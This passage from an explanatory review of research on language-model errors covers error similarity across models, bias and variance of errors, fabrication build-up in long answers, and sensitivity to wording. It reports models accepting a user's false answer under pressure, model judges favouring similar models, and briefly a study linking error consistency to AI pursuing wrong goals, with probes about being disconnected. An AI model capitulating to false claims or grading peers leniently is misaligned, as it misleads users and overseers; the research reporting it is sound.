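Here c_obs is the observed agreement. It uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so it can tell a confident choice from a near tie. The agreement expected by chance, c_exp, assumes that each model is right as often as it actually is, and that it spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models with average probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being right on questions with n options:

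c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

κ is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. They would agree on about 81% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 87%, κ is about 0.30. Two models with 50% accuracy would agree on a third of the questions by chance, so they would need to agree on only about 54% to reach a similar κ.

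Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group that came from other developers, because models from one developer may share training data or be derived from one another. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

### Tempting options

Hard questions could produce this pattern even if models weren't becoming more alike. Suppose a test has 80 ordinary questions, on which wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, and 20 trick questions, on which 90% of wrong answers go to one tempting option. Two weak models miss all 100 questions and choose the same wrong option on 43% of them. Two stronger models miss the same 5 ordinary questions and all 20 trick questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 72% of those 25. Agreement rises because trick questions make up a larger share of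 the errors. On any question that all four models miss, the stronger pair is no more likely to agree than the weaker pair.

Wrong answer keys would have the same effect, because good models would all choose the right answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, questions with wrong keys could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, since a question can be hard without having a tempting wrong option. A more direct test would compare weaker and stronger pairs on the same questions that all of them had missed.

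When someone uses one model to check another, the models' agreement on a wrong answer matters more than its cause. If both models are wrong but give different answers, the user can tell that at least one is wrong. The average pair of models on HELM gives different answers on only 40% of the questions that both get wrong. Models can also share gaps in their knowledge, as Aijaz and colleagues found with facts about Arab culture.

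Shared errors also make models unreliable judges of one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine judges favored models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

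Some measures of similarity between models are misleading. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and reported that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models' errors include the same outcome, so they will be correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happen and two sets of unrelated forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between their errors is 0.86, so the reported 0.77 isn't evidence that the models make similar forecasts.

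### Fallacies that people also commit

Models may share some errors because they learn from text by people who make those errors. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' logical mistakes match those that a theory of human reasoning predicts. One simple example is:

- She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic.
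- She is quiet.
- Therefore, she is clever.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), an earlier study of GPT models, explains how people make this kind of mistake. They treat the first statement as a question about which of two situations is true. The next statement seems to answer it in favor of one situation, so they accept everything in that situation and drop the other. On a similar problem about playing cards, 60% of people drew the wrong conclusion.

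Richardson and colleagues used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They gave these to 38 models and asked what, if anything, followed. They ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

In models with higher Chatbot Arena scores, a larger share of the wrong answers tended to match the predicted fallacy (ρ = 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). The correlation is modest, and Chatbot Arena scores don't measure size. For the 19 models with estimates of training computation, the correlation was 0.49.

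The share of correct answers showed no correlation with Chatbot Arena scores, which suggests that stronger models made about as many errors in total as weaker ones. Since more of those errors were fallacies, stronger models seem to have committed fallacies more often, rather than just making fewer other mistakes.

The scoring may help explain why stronger models did no better overall. Any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, so a model could score a point by repeating a premise, while a more interesting conclusion carried a greater risk of error.

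Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced the number of fallacies that many of the models produced. The order of premises also affects people's reasoning.

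## Whether the remaining errors are consistent or random

Real models, like the invented Models A and B, can make errors that repeat on every try or vary from one try to the next. Researchers can measure how much of a model's total error comes from each kind.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across samples, and variance is the part that changes from sample to sample. To calculate them for a multiple-choice question with options A to D, researchers can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If A is right, the target y is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a sampled answer f is its squared distance from y, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. With f̄ for the average of all the samples, the average error splits exactly into two parts:

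average of |f − y|² = |f̄ − y|² + average of |f − f̄|²

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. The table shows it for four invented models that each answer the question 20 times.

| Answers (A is right) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 20 times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option 5 times | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
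| A 10 times, B 10 times | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| A 18 times, B twice | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last model has the highest error-incoherence, yet it is by far the best. Its bias² and variance are both lower than those of the model that is right half the time, but the ratio is higher because bias² fell more. When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same option, error-incoherence on that question equals accuracy.

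For a whole test, researchers divide the summed variance on all questions by the total error, so the ratio also depends on how errors are spread across questions. Suppose a model is right half the time on each of nine questions and always gives the same wrong answer to a tenth. If it also has only one wrong answer that it gives to each of the nine, its error-incoherence is 0.41. A larger model that is right 99% of the time on each of the nine but still always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth has an error-incoherence of only 0.08, because nearly all its remaining error comes from that one question.

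### Longer thinking and less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this ratio in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting unpredictably.

| Test | Task | Source of variance |
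|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | Changes in the answer or in the probabilities the model states |
| SWE-bench | Fixing problems in real software | Changes in which automatic checks the new code passes |
| Safety questions | Saying how it would respond to being disconnected, for example | Changes in the answer |
| Synthetic optimizer | Moving step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function | Spread of the end points |

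They collected at least 30 samples per question or task from the existing models. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the solved examples before the question. The main results on these two benchmarks use cross-entropy loss in the ratio instead of squared distance, but squared distance gave similar results.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model thought about for longer. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. Among Qwen3 models, thinking length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

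Questions that lead to longer thinking also tend to be harder. A comment on LessWrong calls the result trivial because people and models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But mistakes can become more frequent without becoming less consistent. If a hard question has a tempting wrong option, a model could choose it every time.

Hägele and colleagues also split sampled answers to the same question into those with more thinking than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, meaning that its mistakes varied more from sample to sample.

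That still doesn't show that longer thinking makes errors less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, points out that a long argument can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions, regardless of which model answered them. An early mistake could also cause both longer thinking and an unusual answer.

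A different result suggests that allowing models to think longer does not in itself make their errors less consistent. When the team raised the models' thinking budgets through the developers' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between the long and short samples.

Averaging several answers had a larger effect. The team took 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question. Averaging them in groups of E reduced variance to about 1/E of its original value and didn't change bias. For the invented model that is right 18 times out of 20, averaging five answers would cut the error from 0.20 to about 0.06. It wouldn't change the error of the model that always picks B. Averaging is impractical for many real-world tasks because a system often can't undo one attempt before it makes another.

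The results on safety questions were noisier. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample, but the team chose this example because its variance was unusually high. The team also asked questions without answer options and used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to measure how much the written answers differed. This measure also rose with thinking length, but differences in wording can raise it even when the answers mean the same thing.

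### Easy and hard questions as models grow

To study the effect of model size, the team gave 5,700 MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easiest questions, their errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

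Error-incoherence is a ratio, and it may rise on hard questions simply because the model has improved. A small model might give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, while a larger one with partial knowledge gets it right in some samples. On easy questions, a large model gives the right answer nearly every time, except for a few questions it always misses. Some of those may have wrong answer keys, in which case a model that always gave the right answer would be scored as purely biased. Hägele and colleagues assume that there are no wrong keys.

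The trend on the hardest questions also appeared on GPQA and in the Gemma 3 family, but not for Llama 3 on MMLU. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM notes that Gemma 3's errors became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM argues that the paper therefore overemphasized the cases where larger models' errors became less consistent.

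One of the researchers replied in the post's comments that two of their three settings showed a clear rise with intelligence. But the three settings include a survey and the synthetic optimizer, neither of which measures how consistently a language model answers the same question.

In the survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained their behavior. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are impressions and provide little evidence about the errors of a particular model.

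For the synthetic optimizer, the team trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The models always chose the most probable token, so each would take the same path every time from a given starting point. Variance here therefore means how much the end points differed across 4,096 starting points.

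RobertM also objects to the AI safety conclusions. A powerful system with almost no error could still have an error-incoherence close to 1, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether the system is safe. The researcher answered that a model with mostly random errors would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently across time and copies of itself. In another reply, the team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The revised blog post calls the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and says that bias and variance both fall as models grow.

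The ratio also doesn't show why errors vary. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts, without reporting data, that most errors in long tasks happen because earlier information loses its influence on the model's later choices. Researchers could test this by repeating the information just before the model decides.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Errors can become less consistent without becoming more common. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models also made more errors as they thought for longer. They built counting questions with irrelevant details, prediction tasks with misleading features, complex logic puzzles and questions about AI risks. The Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they thought for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions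 but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed. The team designed the tasks to produce this effect, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it does in normal use.

A commenter on the study's LessWrong post also raised the question of cause, since getting stuck on a problem may make a model both think for longer and be more likely to answer incorrectly. Controlling for question difficulty doesn't rule this out, because the model may get stuck in one sample and not in another.

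Later studies replicate the result mainly when the prompt contains misleading material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. Without it, they were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. This comparison has the weakness that the commenter described.

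*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) avoids that weakness by switching thinking on and off. It tests whether models ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Thinking made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, while larger mixture-of-experts models could benefit from it. Size and design changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Longer thinking can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), Zhou, Ling and colleagues tracked how answers changed as models were allowed more thinking. They found signs of such reversals from about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harmful overthinking from extra text that only wastes time.

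*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* tested 14 models on factual questions and found that longer thinking didn't consistently raise accuracy and often led to more fabrication. Fabrication increased mainly because the models attempted more questions instead of abstaining. Some also invented details that supported an early wrong guess. This is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps models recall stored facts, because that study compared thinking with no thinking, rather than longer thinking with shorter.

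### Errors that build up within an answer

Comparing separate samples can't show whether one error leads to another in the same answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long answers from 11 Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 models with thinking turned off. Prompts from three benchmarks asked for biographies (FActScore), answers to open-ended factual questions (LongFact++) and information about things people had discussed with chatbots (WildHallucinations). A Claude model split the answers into individual claims and checked them against web pages.

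Chakrabarti then estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and how much that share rose by the end. The paper reports the rise relative to the starting rate, so the rate at the end is:

end = start × (1 + relative rise)

For the Qwen3 family, this gives:

| Parameters | FActScore, start | FActScore, end | Relative rise | LongFact++, start | LongFact++, end | Relative rise |
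|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6% | 63.0% | 71.8% | 13.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.8% | 38.3% | 56.9% | 48.5% |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 92.2% | 38.7% | 26.5% | 49.4% | 86.6% |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 69.2% | 63.2% | 21.2% | 41.7% | 96.6% |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 35.9% | 127.2% | 18.7% | 34.1% | 82.1% |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 45.5% | 229.6% | 11.1% | 28.1% | 152.8% |

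On FActScore, the largest model's rate of unsupported claims more than triples during an answer, from 13.8% to about 45%. The smallest model's rate barely changes, but only because nearly all its claims are unsupported from the start. Even by the end, the largest model's rate is less than half the smallest model's.

The same calculation gives similar results for the other families and for WildHallucinations. In every family and on every benchmark, the largest model has a lower rate than the smallest at both the start and the end. The improvement isn't always steady. On FActScore, the 32-billion-parameter model ends with a higher rate than the 14-billion one, but the uncertainty is large enough that this may be noise.

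Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable, reporting a relative rise up to 39 times as large for the 32-billion-parameter model as for the 1.7-billion one on FActScore. But the smaller model's rate started at 90.1%, so it couldn't have risen by more than 11% in relative terms. On LongFact++, the absolute rise is largest for the 4-billion model, at 23 percentage points, compared with 17 for the 32-billion model.

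Odds give a fairer comparison because they have no upper limit. On LongFact++, the odds that a claim is unsupported grow during an answer by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.1 for the largest. The odds also rise more steeply for the largest OLMo and Llama models than for the smallest. On FActScore, the trend is mixed, and the smallest Llama and OLMo models have the steepest rise in their families. The larger models still make fewer unsupported claims, so "reliability scales inversely" is true only of how quickly answers get worse, and only on some benchmarks.

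Answers might also get worse as they go on because of the order of their facts. A biography often opens with the person's nationality and profession, then moves on to less familiar details. A large model may know only the opening facts, while a small one may know none of them. Errors would then become more common towards the end of the large model's answer even if earlier errors didn't cause later ones. Researchers could check this by asking about each later fact in a separate question.

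### How one fabrication follows another

Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. The main comparison uses only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of topics a model knows nothing about.

| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
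| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with model size, mostly because the rate after supported claims falls. But the difference between the two rates is 20 or 21 percentage points for each of the three larger models. Neighboring claims also often cover the same topic, such as a person's education, so one knowledge gap could cause both errors.

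Fabrications later in an answer may be harder to catch by checking whether a model's answers agree with each other. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other samples from the same model. Disagreement was about 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in an answer. Disagreement might also fall for supported claims, which the comparison doesn't include, so this doesn't show that the check gets worse at separating true claims from false ones.

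### Measuring the difference from a stronger model

Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model picks an unsupported token partly by chance and then builds the rest of the answer on it. To study this, Chakrabarti compares the model's probability p for each possible next token x with a stronger model's probability q:

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

The gap is the average of δ, weighted by how likely the model is to choose each token. The risk is the variance of δ around that average. Together they give:

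average of δ² = gap² + risk

These describe disagreement between two models about a single token, whereas the bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues measured describe differences between repeated samples and the right answer.

Against Qwen3-32B, the risk's share of this total rose from 31% for the 1.7-billion model to 49% for the 14-billion one. Both parts shrank, but gap² shrank faster. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that risk becomes more important with scale. However, the share tends to rise whenever two models become more alike. In this invented example, only two years could come next, and the stronger model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%:

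| Smaller model's probabilities | Gap² | Risk | Risk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 3.09 | 1.74 | 36% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.26 | 1.21 | 82% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.002 | 0.11 | 98% |

When the two models nearly agree, the gap is about half the risk. Squaring a gap this small makes it far smaller, so risk accounts for almost all of the total. Larger Qwen3 models are probably closer to Qwen3-32B, and that alone could raise risk's share.

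The comparison also misses errors that the two models share. By the end of a FActScore biography, almost half of Qwen3-32B's claims are unsupported. If a smaller model gives one of these false claims the same probability, δ is zero.

### Reducing the risk during an answer

To test whether risk causes fabrications, Chakrabarti changed the smaller model's probabilities while it wrote. The stronger model ran alongside it. When the smaller model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's preferred token, the software adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for the next few tokens:

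new p(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the gap before the change. The first term in the exponent makes tokens less likely if their δ is far from μ, and λ controls how strongly. The second term keeps the gap at exactly μ, so the change reduces risk without moving the model closer to the stronger one on average.

In six models from the three families, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed about the same length and contained nearly as many claims. In the Qwen3 and OLMo models, increasing the risk instead had little effect or made things worse, so the improvement didn't come from just any disturbance.

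The size of the effect is less certain. Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model. Although the gap stayed fixed, the stronger model's probabilities determined when the method intervened and which tokens it made less likely, so the stronger model's knowledge may have contributed to the improvement. Chakrabarti describes the results as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, not a practical way to run a model. The method requires running the stronger model at every step, and anyone able to do that could use it to answer the question directly.

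A second experiment changed only the text between one unsupported claim and the next, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. But Chakrabarti had selected pairs in which the second claim was unsupported, so even a fresh random sample would have turned some of them into supported claims. For Qwen3-8B, the change prevented 33% to 39% of them. In the earlier comparison, about half of that model's claims after an unsupported one were supported without any intervention. Resampling the same text with the original probabilities would show whether reducing the risk prevents more fabrications than resampling alone.

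## Whether correct answers depend on wording and context

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary by chance, but people rarely phrase a request the same way. An answer is brittle if it is right in one wording or context and wrong after a change that shouldn't matter. Zhou and colleagues found that post-training made models more consistent across 15 wordings, but this doesn't establish whether increasing model size has the same effect.

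### When accuracy and the drop both rise

To test for brittleness, researchers write several variants of each question. They can then calculate average accuracy across all variants, the share of questions a model gets right in every variant, and the difference between the two.

In this invented example, three models answer 100 questions in ten wordings each. "Sometimes right" means right in five of the ten.

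| Model | Always right | Sometimes right | Never right | Average accuracy | Right in every wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 10 | 60 | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Medium | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Large | 90 | 8 | 2 | 94% | 90% | 4 points |

The medium model gets twice as many questions right in every wording as the small one, yet its drop in accuracy across wordings is three times as large. The small model's drop is lower only because it misses most questions however they are phrased. A model that always answered wrongly would have no drop, so a larger drop doesn't show that a model has got worse.

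### Ten versions of one instruction

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions software can check, such as a minimum word count. It adds nine variants of each prompt. Three reword it, three add a compatible instruction, and three change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passes an item only if it follows the instructions in all ten versions.

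GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, passing 95.9% of the original prompts and 78.4% of the ten-version items. Qwen3-0.6B's pass rate fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Larger models were generally more reliable, but Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B. Llama 3.3 70B passed 71.0% of the ten-version items and Llama 3.1 70B only 57.1%, so training can make a large difference between models of the same size.

Some of this reflects changes to the task, such as asking for 450 words instead of 400, rather than brittleness. When the test included only the original prompt and its three rewordings, GPT-5 passed 90.4% of items, a drop of 5.5 points, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B passed 41.4%, a drop of 16.6 points.

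The table shows results for instructions about the number of words. The averages appear to cover all ten versions. The last column shows how often a model would pass all ten if it had the same chance of passing each one, independently of the others.

| Model | Average accuracy | All ten right | All ten right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 80.0% | 61% |
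| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 70.0% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 40.0% | 16% |

Every model answered all versions of an item correctly more often than it would have if its errors were independent, so the failures cluster on certain items. The drop from average accuracy to the share of items answered correctly in every version is 8 points for GPT-5 and 43 for Qwen3-32B, but most of that difference follows from how accurate each model is overall. Qwen3-32B failed about four times as many single prompts as GPT-5 and had five times as many items with at least one failure, so it is only slightly more brittle than its accuracy would suggest.

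GPT-5 was much less reliable on some other instructions. When asked to write the whole response in capital letters, it averaged 80.4% but got all ten versions right for only 44.0% of items. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may not learn well which tokens contain lowercase letters.

Many of the failures were on instructions the models were able to follow. When software could choose a passing response from three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B. This method works only for instructions that software can check.

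### Equivalent wordings, different results

An October 2026 audit kept the task the same and changed only the phrasing. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, wrote 100 short requests, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The table shows how often 11 models produced exactly the right number of words:

| Instruction | Right length |
|---|---|
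| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

At least 62% of the responses that had the right length under the first wording must have become the wrong length under the last. Misunderstanding probably isn't the whole explanation, because five people all agreed that the second wording requires exactly N words, and the models still did 12 points worse with it.

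Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain why models fail to follow instructions. In a separate test of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive instruction lowered the success rate from 54.9% to 36.7%. When the task was to produce JSON, a strict data format, telling models what to avoid worked better than telling them what to do, but even then only 20.6% of responses succeeded.

The wording also changed which model ranked first. Replacing "Answer using exactly N words" with "Use no word count except N" moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro from seventh to third.

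A model can be sensitive to wording on one task but not on another. Wording barely affected Claude Haiku 4.5 when it had to use a given keyword exactly once. But when it had to write 8 to 12 words, its success rate varied by 24 points between wordings, compared with 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The audit can't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in many other ways. It also ran GPT-5.5 with thinking turned off, and a model that can count its words before answering might do better.

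Wording affects large models on multiple-choice tests too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored several paraphrases of each answer option instead of a single wording. This cut the gap between English and Spanish scores on a science test from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron 3 120B. Part of the apparent knowledge gap between the languages therefore came from phrasing.

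### New numbers and irrelevant details

In October 2024, brittleness became a prominent argument that language models don't really reason. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. One possible reason is that the models had seen the originals in training.

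Size doesn't explain which models had the largest drops. The drop was negligible for Llama 3 8B but larger for Gemma 2 9B, which has about as many parameters. Apple, where most of the team worked, later said this lack of robustness especially affects smaller models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized the variation in scores across the 50 sets of 100 problems. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But if a model had an 80% probability of solving each problem, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 18 points. The variation shows that a model can solve one version of a problem and miss another, but it doesn't show that the model is unusually brittle.

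*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions of the problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and four of the eight changes were no longer significant after adjusting for this. With only 100 original problems, the test could have missed small drops in the other models.

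In a 2024 Apple study, adding a detail to a problem that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Apple did not release the altered problems, so a rerun in March 2026 used new details written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 again did much worse.

However, many of the added details could reasonably have changed the answer. One was that three of a player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 details as clearly irrelevant. On the problems with those details, accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points for any of the three models, which is within the range of chance.

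This applied to GPT-4o as well as the newer models, so flaws in the test probably explain much of the original result. But the filter may have made the test too easy, since a detail that one model identifies as irrelevant may also be easy for other models to ignore.

### Abandoning a correct answer

A model can also give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user insists on a wrong one. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, measured this with a method they call Knowledge Answer Divergence. They started with 1,500 factual questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. Then they proposed a plausible false answer in up to four messages, which contradicted the model, asserted the false answer confidently, insisted on it and appealed to an authority. They counted how often the model explicitly accepted the false answer:

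| Model | Questions that qualified | Accepted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% |

The larger Qwen models gave in less often, but the larger Llama model gave in about as often as the smaller one. Different questions qualified for each model, which could distort the comparison. On the 78 questions that qualified for all three Qwen models, the rate of giving in still fell by 45 points from the smallest model to the largest.

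The two-wording rule excludes answers that were already unstable, which means the models often changed even fairly stable ones. All of these models are small, and the researchers ran compressed versions of them, so the results can't show how often a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would change its answers.

The rates also depend on how the user pushes back. The team wrote 12 other single-message challenges and compared them with a standard one. On average, the acceptance rate was 13 points lower with the new challenges for Qwen 3.5 4B and 22 points lower for Llama 3.2 3B. For the Qwen model, the rates for individual challenges ranged from 22 points below the standard one to 8 points above it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly reports that an earlier result about which kind of pushback affects a model most disappeared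 for one model when the researchers averaged over five wordings of each kind.

A model that accepts a false answer during a conversation may still know the correct one. Dutta and colleagues took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false answer and asked the question again. The model answered correctly 16 times when it was given the whole conversation, and 42 times when they replaced the conversation with only the original question and a neutral reply.

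Ignoring the conversation isn't a general solution, because users are sometimes right. The team tested a rule that, when a model changes its answer, discards the conversation and asks the question again. On 200 cases in which the user's correction was right, the rule reduced the number of correct answers from 163 to 0.

### Asking one question in steps

Splitting a question into steps changes more than its wording, but the underlying facts stay the same, as with reversed questions. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,433 questions that can be split into steps, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered each question in three ways: directly, with a list of sub-questions, and by answering the sub-questions one at a time.

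Larger models were more accurate, and their answers agreed more often across the three methods. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the six question sets, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer directly and with the list 11% of the time, compared with 26% for Llama 3.3 70B and 65% for GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.1 answered the sub-questions one at a time, the figure was 60%. Some of GPT-5.1's disagreements may come from random sampling, because the researchers couldn't set it to greedy sampling as they did with the other models.

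Agreement counts matching wrong answers as well as right ones. For brittleness, the more useful figure is how often a right answer became wrong when the model received the list of sub-questions. It can be calculated from the study's results. The table gives numbers per 100 questions for MuSiQue and an easier set, Bamboogle:

| Model | Bamboogle, right directly | Bamboogle, right then wrong | MuSiQue, right directly | MuSiQue, right then wrong |
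|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 | 4.1 | 24.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | 4.0 | 53.9 | 8.6 |

On Bamboogle, the share of right answers that became wrong fell from 31% for the smallest model to 9% and 5% for the two stronger ones. On MuSiQue, the shares were 38%, 37% and 16%. But the two stronger models started with many more right answers on MuSiQue, so more than twice as many became wrong as with the smallest model. Similarly, in the invented example, the medium model had more brittle answers than the small one because it missed fewer questions outright.

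This suggests that as models grow, their answers become less brittle on questions they mostly get right and more brittle on harder ones, which smaller models miss in any wording. The evidence for the increase on harder questions is weaker. The three Qwen models in the study showed no clear trend on MuSiQue, with about 7, 5 and 7 broken answers per 100 questions as size increased. GPT-5.1 also differs from the Llama models in training, not just, presumably, in size.

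Wrong answers became more stable too. By the same calculation, the list of sub-questions left about 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on MuSiQue unchanged, compared with 14% for Llama 3.3 70B and 42% for GPT-5.1. This makes it harder to catch errors by asking a question in two ways and checking whether the answers differ. On another dataset, CRAG, that check caught only 40% of GPT-5.1's errors.

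## Whether internal representations become cleaner or more tangled

A model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another may be using separate internal mechanisms for the two. Larger models give such inconsistent answers less often on questions they mostly get right. But a large enough collection of special cases can give the same answers as one general mechanism, so this consistency doesn't show that larger models have cleaner internal representations.

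Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, challenge the assumption that better performance implies better internal representations. Their "fractured entangled representation hypothesis" is that ordinary training tends to produce disorderly representations, even when the network's output is perfect. A representation is fractured if the network stores the same regularity several times in unconnected pieces, as it would if it had one mechanism for counting apples and another for counting bricks. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as they would if the kind of object changed the count.

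### Two networks that draw the same skull

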